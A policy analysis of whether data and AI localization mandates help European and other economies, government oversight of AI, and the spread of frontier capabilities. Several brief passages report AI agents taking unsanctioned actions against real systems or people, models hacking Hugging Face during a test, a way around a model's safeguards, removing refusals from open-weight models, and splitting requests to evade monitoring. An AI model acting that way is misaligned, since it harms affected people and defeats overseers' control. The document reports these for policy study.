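Startups need investors before they have many customers, so investors' reactions can decide which companies get started. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with those elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that after the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. Early-stage deals fell by 34 percent, and deals for companies up to three years old fell by about 30 percent. The decline was also larger for companies that relied more on data.

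A comparison with the United States could exaggerate the loss. If an American investor backs a startup in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses one deal and the United States gains one, so the gap between them grows by two. But the study found a similar fall in the EU relative to the rest of the world, so such shifts are unlikely to explain most of the result.

American investors pulled back more than European ones. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with data through 2019, found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21 percent relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 13 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. American investors also became more likely to join deals as junior partners, presumably because a European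 lead investor could judge the legal risks better.

European investors would struggle to replace foreign ones. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture capital funds larger than $1 billion, while the EU has had 11. If a localization mandate deterred foreign investors in the same way, young domestic companies would lose funding they couldn't easily replace at home. But a mandate also guarantees some demand for local data centers and clouds, which might attract investors to those businesses. This can't be tested with the GDPR studies, because the GDPR doesn't require anyone to buy from a European supplier.

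### Foreign companies under data rules

After the GDPR took effect, apps from outside the EU held a larger share of the places on European app charts, the opposite of a protectionist effect. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this in *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*, which studied the charts of top-performing apps in Apple's store over 26 months, covering 27,745 pairs of countries.

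The evidence best fits the explanation that Europeans trusted foreign apps more once those apps had to follow the same law as European ones. The shift toward foreign apps was larger for free apps, for types of apps that need more data, and in the countries where people worry most about privacy. Two other explanations fit less well. If the work of complying had made European developers' apps worse, those apps should also have slipped on charts outside Europe, but they didn't. If foreign apps had gained only because European developers left the market, the European apps that remained should have gained too, but they lost ground.

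A localization mandate might provide similar reassurance about the foreign companies that comply with it. But a ban on transfers may keep other foreign companies from offering their services at all, and those companies would not benefit from any added trust.

The earlier finding that AI raises a digital service's foreign users more than tenfold, but has half that effect where data rules are strict, comes from *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* (Sun and Trefler, 2023). Sun and Trefler examined 35,575 popular apps from 2015 to 2020 and measured how much AI each app contained by using a language model to match it with its developer's AI patents. They used differences in developers' costs of adopting AI to separate the effect of AI from that of the app's general quality.

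A later estimate of AI's effect is much smaller. *Discussant Comments on The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation* (Chen 2025) describes a new version of the study in which AI triples digital exports, though data rules still cut the effect by about half. The implied loss from strict rules is therefore much smaller too. If the rules halve the logarithm of the effect, as is usual in such models, the 2023 estimate implies that AI multiplies foreign users by about 14, or by about 4 under strict rules. The 2025 estimate implies that it multiplies exports by 3, or by 1.7 under strict rules.

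Chen asked how the measure would deal with apps that use open-source or licensed AI, which leaves no patent in the developer's name. Many developers now rent a model instead of inventing one, so this matters more than it did in the years the data cover. She also asked whether early, popular American products such as Google's apps owed their foreign users to network effects, and whether other regulations could be restricting data flows. Sun and Trefler note that the countries with strong restrictions are usually autocracies. Many autocracies also censor foreign apps, so some of the loss the study attributes to data rules may be due to censorship.

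China shows what can happen when a market loses foreign competitors. It had long blocked services such as Facebook and Google, but many people reached them through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. In January 2017 the government restricted VPNs. *Competition and Privacy* (Wang 2026) compares app categories in which China had banned major foreign products, such as chat and news, with categories it had mostly left alone, such as banking and weather. Concentration rose substantially in the censored categories relative to the others.

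Wang then examined over 300,000 old installation files to see which permissions the permitted apps requested on users' phones. After the crackdown, apps in the censored categories requested more permissions, including sensitive ones, and the increase was largest for communication, social and video apps. The apps had not become noticeably more complex, so new features don't explain the increase. The likely reason is that dissatisfied users had fewer alternatives. The Chinese rule was censorship and much harsher than a localization mandate. Still, a mandate that drives out foreign services could also weaken competitive pressure on domestic companies, and so reduce the privacy that governments often say they want to protect.

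### Mandates in China, India and Russia

China's rules on exporting data are closer to a true localization mandate. In *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfer Policies*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023) expected the rules to shift business from foreign companies to Chinese ones, and from small Chinese companies to large ones, producing national champions. At the time, a company that held personal data on more than a million people had to pass a government security assessment before exporting any. The process could take months, and the approval lasted two years.

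This was a forecast based partly on experience with the GDPR. It is plausible for foreign companies, since they have more reason to send data abroad. Yahoo closed its remaining services in mainland China on 1 November 2021, the day the country's new privacy law took effect, though it had little business left there. The forecast is less convincing for small Chinese companies. Those below the thresholds could sign a standard contract instead of undergoing the assessment, and most small exporters have not needed even the contract since the 2024 exemption.

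Localization rules can benefit foreign companies, as India's rule on payment data did. In 2021, the central bank barred Mastercard from taking new customers because it had not met the rule's storage requirement. RBL Bank, whose credit cards used Mastercard's network, quickly signed an agreement with Visa, which is also American and even larger but had met the requirement.

Russia blocked LinkedIn in November 2016 for keeping Russians' data abroad. Facebook and Twitter also failed to move their data, but for years Russia only fined them. A government may hesitate to block a service that much of the population uses every day, which gives the largest foreign companies some protection that smaller ones lack. These cases illustrate how a mandate can favor large companies, but not how often it does.

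### The market for sovereign clouds

European cloud companies' share of the European market fell by about half between 2017 and 2022, while Europe's rules on data transfers became stricter. Their sales still grew because the market more than doubled, but much more slowly than those of their American rivals. The GDPR's restrictions on data transfers didn't prevent this loss of share, partly because American companies could offer their customers data centers in Europe. The European share might have fallen further without the law.

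The American companies now sell products designed to answer worries about sovereignty. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the hyperscalers' offerings into three types:

| Type of cloud | Who runs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls | The hyperscaler, which stores data locally and may let customers hold the encryption keys | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud |
| Partner-operated cloud | A local company, using the hyperscaler's technology | S3NS (Thales, with Google) and Bleu (Orange and Capgemini, with Microsoft), both in France |
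| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance, on machines cut off from the hyperscaler's global network | Google Distributed Cloud |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a partial exception. It is separate from Amazon's other systems and has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore think it provides less protection from American legal orders than a cloud with a local owner.

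These products cost more to run than ordinary clouds, but hyperscalers can spread the cost of designing them over customers in many countries. Most of the local partners are also large companies, such as Thales, a defense contractor, and Orange, France's biggest telecom operator. Rules that favor local ownership can therefore help big domestic companies that resell American technology while doing little for independent providers.

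Chipmakers and AI developers have also benefited. Nvidia reportedly earns about $30 billion a year from sovereign AI projects, or 14 percent of its revenue. By June 2026 it had helped set up AI data centers in 25 countries, often with the national telecom operator, such as Ooredoo in Qatar. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships. Some of these projects help small companies, because local developers who previously had low priority for chips can now rent them. But Meinhardt and colleagues warn that a country that builds everything on Nvidia's hardware would find it expensive to switch, because its programmers would have to rewrite much of their code.

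Some European companies are winning business. The European Central Bank chose the French company OVHcloud for its digital euro project. Germany's STACKIT, which belongs to Lidl's owner, the Schwarz Group, presents itself as a European hyperscaler. Other companies around the world sell sovereign AI products, but most build on foreign technology.

Smaller European providers fear that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act will leave them out. Lauwereys reported that their association, CISPE, expects this to increase Europe's dependence on American technology. The annual audits that start at level 2 would take a larger share of a small provider's revenue. If an audit cost €300,000, it would take 3 percent of the revenue of a provider with sales of €10 million, but 0.03 percent for one with sales of €1 billion. If small providers don't qualify, public buyers will have to choose among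 a few large European companies, partnerships that use American software and, at the lower levels, the hyperscalers.

The European Commission replied that sovereignty depends on whether companies designed, developed and manufactured the technology in Europe, not on the provider's nationality. That describes the Act's bonus for European technology better than its assurance levels, since foreign control alone disqualifies a provider from level 3. The reply also doesn't address CISPE's complaint about European companies that are too small or too dependent on foreign components to qualify. A simple remedy would be to pay for small providers' audits or let several apply together, though neither would help a provider whose software comes from the United States.

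### South Korea's security certificate

South Korea has already tried to reserve part of its cloud market. Since 2016, clouds that serve public bodies have needed a certificate under the Cloud Security Assurance Program. The program originally required providers to keep public bodies' data in the country, on machines physically separate from other customers' machines. Hyperscalers normally let many customers share the same machines, so they would have had to build a separate cloud for the Korean government. In practice, the public market went to domestic companies such as Naver, KT and NHN. American companies have complained about the rule for years. CCIA's *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in Asia the Pacific* (2025) counts 56 localization mandates and restrictions on cloud services across the region.

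These companies did not come to dominate the rest of the market. South Korea's competition authority found that Amazon had a little over 60 percent of the country's cloud market in 2021, compared with about 7 percent for Naver. Amazon's share had fallen from close to 80 percent two years earlier, but the competitors gaining on it included Microsoft, which had a larger share than Naver. The guaranteed public customers may have helped Naver grow, but they were probably too small a part of the market for it to match Amazon.

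In 2023 the South Korean government divided the certificate into three grades. The lowest covers systems without sensitive personal data. It lets providers separate public-sector customers from others with software instead of separate machines, but the data must still stay in the country. Microsoft obtained this grade in late 2024, and Google and Amazon followed in early 2025. Domestic companies still do all the more sensitive work. How much of the newly opened work they keep will show whether nearly a decade of protection made them competitive.

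## Does local hosting give governments better safety oversight?

Local hosting makes it easier for a government to stop an AI system, but does much less to help the government find out what the system can do. The EU can demand documents from any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, and British officials test American models because the developers give them access. Neither method requires a local data center.

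Supporters argue that local hosting lets a state enforce its rules directly. If a model runs in Lyon, a French judge can send officers into the building to copy the records, question the engineers and, if necessary, cut the power. If it runs in Virginia, French officials have to ask the company or the US government for help, and either may refuse or take months. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes a view in which states that host AI computing are better placed to impose their rules than states that don't. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* lists enforcing standards and managing access among the reasons the location of AI computing matters.

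Opponents reply that if a developer serves one model from twenty countries, each national regulator can inspect only the requests that reach machines in its country. Each regulator also needs people who can test a frontier model, and such people are scarce. Developers have a reason to move work to the country with the least scrutiny. Officials who inspect a data center that only runs finished models can't see how the developer trained them, although most dangerous abilities come from training.

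The two sides are partly talking about different regulatory powers. A regulator may want to obtain information, test a model, stop a system or set conditions on its sale, and local hosting helps with some of these more than others.

### Jurisdiction over places and over companies

International law recognizes a state's claims over activity on its territory and over its own companies abroad. A localization mandate strengthens only the territorial claim.

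Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States to see how often the two claims point to different governments. In mid-2024, they asked an AI search tool the same question about national computing projects in each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and searched further where the tool found nothing. They found existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, and used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

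| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | Investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for about half of the investment, because their projects are much larger. Their share of investment could be higher, since over a third of the investment has no identified operator. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75 percent. Richardson and colleagues also put the foreign-operated share of total investment at about 53 percent, but that figure seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, it is about 49 percent.

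The word "operator" covers companies with very different degrees of control. The researchers' list of American operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. An order to Equinix could achieve less than an order to Amazon. It could shut off a customer's electricity but wouldn't reveal what the customer's model was doing.

The researchers also estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. They start with an outside estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. The result is probably too high because, as they acknowledge, public data on Chinese data centers are poor. If China had a third of the capacity outside the United States, and American companies ran none of that third but half of the rest, the American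 total would be about 69 percent.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) is a census of nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. It separates three questions: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, who owns the data centers, and who supplies the chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine had chips that could only run them. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

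American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 of the regions are in the United States, so American companies must run at least 61 of the 106 in other countries. The census doesn't count the chips in each region, and it leaves out smaller local providers and private clusters. Among the providers it covers, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centers run by their own companies.

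Most governments that host AI computing share jurisdiction with the operator's home government. The host government can enter the data center, but the people who understand the system may work in California, outside its jurisdiction. The operator's home government can often act faster, as the US order against Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. A mandate that also required local ownership would reduce this overlap, but only if domestic companies could run the models.

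### Obtaining information

An inspector cannot tell what a data center's servers are doing by looking at them. The inspector needs the operator's records, and even those give only partial information.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries for AI regulators, much as banks do for governments fighting money laundering. The companies would secure the systems they host, keep records of customers who use very large amounts of computing, verify what those customers tell the government, and cut off any who break the rules. A cloud company already knows from its billing records and equipment how much computing each customer uses. Heim and colleagues think it could probably also tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

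A compute provider can't tell what data a customer trained a model on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Further research might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. The proposal also excludes services that sell access to a finished model, which is how most ministries and companies use AI. The company selling the model holds the most useful records there.

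The intermediary scheme depends more on who operates the machines than on where they are. The US government could ask Amazon about a customer of its Frankfurt data centers, and Germany could ask Amazon's German subsidiary. US requests of this kind would cause privacy disputes, since Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. For allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that the cloud company report to the government of the country where the customer is based. A French customer's records would then go to France even if the machines were in Ohio, which would give France some of the information it might otherwise seek through a localization mandate.

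The scheme has weak points. Google would have to report on itself, because it is both a cloud company and an AI developer, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to developers. Heim and colleagues therefore want outside checks on the cloud companies too. A developer could also split a training run among several providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations and a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ were divided equally among four countries, each regulator would see only 3 × 10²⁵. The regulators would have to pool their records to detect the full run, wherever the machines were. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American order on which the researchers had modeled their plan.

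The EU relies on access to its market instead. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including models that foreign companies sell in the EU. The main powers are to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), request corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Chinese business reporter Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

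The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists appointing a representative among the steps the office expects providers to have taken. European officials can question the representative in the EU even if the company has no servers there. Mätzler's firm represents such companies, so it benefits from this requirement.

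Officials who have a right to ask questions still need to know when something has happened. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. Local hosting would not have solved this, because a European data center that only ran released models would have had no record of OpenAI's internal test. Requiring companies to report incidents quickly would help more.

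### Testing models

Testers need time with the engineers who built the model and access to the model itself, preferably before release and with its safeguards switched off. They can usually get all of this over a network. In late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The tests did not require the models to run in Britain.

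The institute's testing also uncovers problems that nobody would see by inspecting a data center. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute recorded 19 events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill. It can't block a release or compel an American company to hand over a model early.

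Article 92 of the AI Act gives the EU a legal right to test models, but the EU has few people to do it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. If each of the 27 member states wanted a unit that large to examine models on its own soil, the EU would need 972 specialists. The shortage of testers is the best argument against splitting oversight among countries, because it is much harder to fix than a shortage of buildings.

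Most other governments have neither the British institute's access nor the EU's legal powers. Schwab and colleagues examined the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

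A government might ask a developer for safety tests in return for a fast building permit. But having a local copy of a model doesn't give the government a right to examine it. Meinhardt and colleagues found that OpenAI's sovereign AI products give countries local access to its models without letting them inspect or modify the underlying systems.

Domestic computing helps oversight most with open-weight models, because testers can download and examine them without the developer's permission. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that a government with substantial public computing can support independent testing, but also needs staff who can test a system and monitor it afterward. A government could get this computing by buying a cluster for its testers, without requiring every hospital and bank to keep its AI in the country.

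### Stopping a system

A government that controls the building where an AI model runs can shut down the machines even if the operator refuses to cooperate, has gone bankrupt or can't be found. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off other people's copies, so an order to the local operator may be the only effective one.

The EU can also order a company to stop selling a model. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company with servers abroad would have to carry out the order itself by blocking European customers. Large companies with European revenue would probably comply, but a small company with no European staff or assets might not. The EU could then do little more than try to block its website.

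A local shutdown has limits too. If the company serves the same model from Virginia, French users may be able to switch to that copy unless the government also restricts its sale. A localization mandate also doesn't bring an attacker's computers into the country. It moves a French hospital's own AI, but an attack on the hospital is much more likely to come from outside, such as from a criminal group using an AI agent. That group has no reason to obey a French hosting rule and will probably run the agent somewhere else.

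Local hosting gives a government the best emergency control over systems that lawful domestic customers use. That control could be valuable if an AI agent that runs payments or power supplies malfunctioned. The government would still need someone on duty who could recognize the problem and knew which machines to turn off.

### Setting conditions of sale

A government can also make a foreign company meet safety rules before selling a model in its market, wherever the model runs. The strength of this power depends mainly on how much money the company would lose by leaving. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that EU fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, so a company with revenue of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. A country with a small market can write the same rule, but a company may leave rather than obey it.

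Researchers disagree about how much EU rules change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for European customers. Another view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code would follow it worldwide because building a separate version for each market would be expensive. This second argument is stronger for measures that developers take during training than for filters, which a company can set differently in each country.

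Politics also limits oversight. Leicht argues that the EU would find it hard to enforce its law against frontier developers, partly because the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so nobody yet knows whether it would recall a popular American model during a trade dispute.

A localization mandate could strengthen a government's power to set conditions on sales, because a developer that has already spent money on a local data center is easier to bargain with. But if the mandate leads the developer to stay out of the market, the government has no sales to set conditions on. The first outcome is more likely in Germany and the second in a country like Rwanda.

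### When the developer can't see the system

Disconnected clouds, the strictest sovereign deployments, create a different safety problem because the model's developer may be unable to see misuse, deliver an urgent update or withdraw a dangerous version. Meinhardt and colleagues cite systems run by the company DNeX in Malaysia and Amazon's cloud for British intelligence agencies as examples. The same isolation can keep such a system working if a foreign government orders a cut-off, and it prevents foreigners from seeing secret requests.

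Safety updates can take longer to reach disconnected systems. In June, Anthropic trained a filter to block a known way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it could apply the filter to every copy that it or its cloud partners ran. On a disconnected system, a new filter offers no protection until local staff receive, check and install it, which could take weeks in a secure facility.

Developers may be unable to see misuse on ordinary clouds too. According to Amazon's documentation in 2025 for Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, the models' developers had no access to customers' requests or the answers. Microsoft might store requests to its OpenAI service for up to 30 days to check for abuse, according to its documentation, but approved customers could opt out of both storage and human review. Both cloud companies could still run automatic checks and withdraw a model at the developer's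 request, as Amazon did with Fable 5, whereas a disconnected system may lack both protections.

The companies' sovereignty promises mostly concern the secrecy of customers' data and access to it. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud who hold their own encryption keys can make their stored data unreadable to Microsoft at any time by revoking access. Microsoft and Amazon have also committed to compensating European customers if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. These promises do little to protect other people from a customer who misuses the model.

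The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could widen this gap. It would ban training foreign-operated AI systems on data from services at level 2 and above. Read literally, this would stop an American developer from using an attack discovered in a European ministry's records to train a better filter. An exception for records of attacks, with personal details removed, would reduce the ministry's privacy only slightly.

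It is unclear how isolated these systems are. Meinhardt and colleagues cite doubts that European defense agencies have escaped the risk of a foreign kill switch, because their systems are so closely integrated with American clouds. If those doubts are justified, a developer might still be able to withdraw an unsafe model, but the customer would be paying for independence it didn't have.

If a developer has full power to recall a model, no one can guarantee that a foreign government won't use the developer to cut the model off. One compromise would be a license that expires unless the developer renews it every 90 days. The developer could then retire an unsafe model within 90 days, and a government facing a political cut-off would have up to 90 days to switch to another model, but this delay would be far too long in an emergency.

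### Letting local operators monitor instead

Supporters of isolated deployments reply that local operators can do the monitoring. These operators hold the records, speak the language and know their customers. They may also have clearance to read material that no defense ministry would show to a foreign company. For the most secret uses, local monitoring may be the only kind a government will accept.

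*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives some support to this reply. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run, and finds that 15 rely on technology that large commercial providers already use. Some, such as account limits and filters outside the model, can keep working after a customer modifies the model. A local operator could install many of them. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, although a second person rechecked seven, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

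But governments still need people to run the technology. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) argues that a country has to keep auditing and updating a model for as long as it is in use, because later changes can alter its behavior. It warns that India is building computing capacity and domestic models without a coordinated plan for this work. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) likewise distinguishes legal control over a system from the practical ability to observe it and act on what one sees. A ministry can get legal control by signing a contract, but it has to hire and train people to gain that practical ability.

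A local operator also can't see what happens at other sites. Suppose a criminal group spreads 1,000 suspicious requests evenly across accounts at 20 operators, each of which investigates after 200. Each operator sees only 50 and does nothing, while a developer monitoring all 20 sites and using the same threshold would investigate after the first 200. The operators could largely solve this problem by sharing technical descriptions of suspected attacks without the customers' documents, but they would have to agree on a format and trust one another with the reports.

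Oversight is harder when the government itself misuses the system. If a security service uses a model to track journalists, the local operator may answer to the same ministry. Ansari found none of the 20 methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model. A foreign developer might detect the abuse on a connected system and suspend the account. On an isolated system, the developer's usage policy would still forbid the abuse, but only an independent domestic body could check for it, such as a court or a parliamentary committee with its own technical staff and a legal right to read the logs.

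## Does localization spread frontier capabilities?

Localization mandates probably spread frontier AI less than open-weight releases already do, though AI can spread in several ways. A country has access to a frontier model if its people can send requests to it, wherever it runs. It possesses the model if it holds the weights and can run them on its own machines. Building a new frontier model takes much more, including a very large computing cluster, a lot of electricity and experienced researchers.

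A strict mandate usually reduces a country's access to frontier models, because some foreign developers won't install their models there. It tends to increase possession of model weights within the country, because customers switch to open-weight models and a few closed-model developers agree to install copies locally. It does little to help the country build frontier models itself.

### More countries with chips, but small clusters

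A government could later use the chips that a strict mandate brings into the country to train its own models. How far it would get depends mainly on how many it has:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs at the start of 2025. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. A cluster of 5,000 would need 19 months, by which time the model would be out of date, and one of 1,024 would need almost eight years. Ten countries with 10,000 chips each would together have as much computing power as the 100,000-chip cluster, but each would need more than nine months to train the model alone.

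Most national projects are small. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They judge that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on track to build frontier models independently. All 50 top-ranked models in the index they cite come from those two countries. About 70 percent of the sovereign AI projects in the same index have a foreign partner, usually an American one, which means much of the expertise remains foreign too.

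The EU's planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 chips each, enough for serious training, but progress has been slow. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun. By comparison, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 chips by that December.

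A government laboratory with a small cluster can still modify an open-weight model that someone else has trained, because this takes far fewer chips than training one. It can teach the model a national language or make it stop refusing dangerous requests. The chips that a mandate brings into a country therefore matter more for running and modifying models than for building them.

### American rules on chip exports

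The US government can limit how many chips a sovereign project gets, because American companies design nearly all the leading ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, known as the diffusion rule, that sorted countries into three tiers. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, describes them:

- **Tier 1:** 18 close allies, including Britain, France and Germany, could buy American chips more or less freely.
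- **Tier 2:** Most of the world, including EU members such as Poland, faced caps on the number of chips it could import.
- **Tier 3:** About 25 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none.

The rule also put export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models. A middle-tier country that required developers to host a controlled model locally could therefore have needed American permission for the weights as well as the chips.

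The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, before the rule's main requirements took effect. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The repeal was part of a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries.

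Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips that go into a data center providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because officials fear that chips sold there will end up in China.

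Sales to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in those five countries, although the exporter has to report them. A supplier therefore needs a license to sell chips to a Malaysian telecom company for a national cloud, but not to sell the same chips to Microsoft for a data center in Malaysia. This makes it easier to comply with a mandate that only requires data to stay in Malaysia than with one that requires local ownership.

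The Gulf states have obtained chips through agreements with Washington. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and got a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. A campus that size could hold more than two million chips at the power use per chip of the newest large clusters. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans 2.2 gigawatts of data centers on similar terms. These projects would put far more frontier-scale computing abroad than any localization mandate has, but the US government would set the conditions and American companies would run part of the computing.

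Export controls on software have a poor record. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and the restrictions collapsed largely because anyone could copy the programs. Chips can't be copied like software, so controls on them are likely to last longer than controls on model weights.

### Model weights at more sites

A developer that serves customers in many countries from one data center has to protect the weights in one place. If each country requires local hosting, it has to protect many copies, and a thief needs only one. If each site has a chance *p* of losing its copy in a year, and thefts at different sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft across *n* sites is

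1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a developer has 30 sites, each with an independent 1 percent chance of theft a year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 26 percent. Ten more sites of the same quality raise it to 33 percent, but ten with a 5 percent chance each raise it to 56 percent. The 1 and 5 percent are invented, and real break-ins aren't independent, since one software flaw could expose every site at once. Still, the example shows why the security of the added sites matters more than their number. A mandate that lets Amazon or Microsoft host the model in another of their own data centers adds little risk, but one that requires a new local operator could add much more.

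A model's size gives some protection against theft. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A thief could copy a closed model of that size in just over three hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the site limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, enough to send text answers to several hundred people at once, the copying would take about 130 days, and someone might notice it in that time.

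Such limits don't stop an employee from walking out with the disks. They also don't help much if the thief is the host government, which controls the building and may have vetted the staff. A disconnected cloud is the hardest case because the developer can't see its logs, although it also has no outgoing connection for a hacker to use. The developer could keep the weights encrypted and send the key only to chips it has checked. But then it could also withhold the key, which would bring back the risk of a foreign cut-off.

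Developers can refuse to host their best models in places they don't trust. That reduces the risk of theft, but under a localization mandate it also means that users in those places lose access to the models.

### Public money for national models

Governments that want AI under their own control often pay for domestic models, and some release them publicly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The United Arab Emirates has published its Falcon models, and a group of British companies is training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI. Projects like these train engineers and serve languages that large companies neglect. They haven't spread frontier capabilities, because none of the models is at the frontier.

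Frazier, by contrast, expects sovereignty to reduce openness. He argues that governments that treat AI as a national security matter will move money, chips and researchers into secret, state-controlled projects, leaving less for open ones. So far, the Swiss, Emirati and British models are evidence against this. But a government has little reason to keep a second-rate model secret, and it might be less open with one that could find flaws in a rival's power grid.

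### Open-weight releases spread capabilities faster

The most capable open-weight models come mainly from Chinese companies, and anyone can download them within months of a comparable closed model's release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

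The 93-day lag changes over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best existing systems than behind the best on sale.

The delay is longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated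 company networks, where the gap was larger. The October figure predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two studies used different tests.

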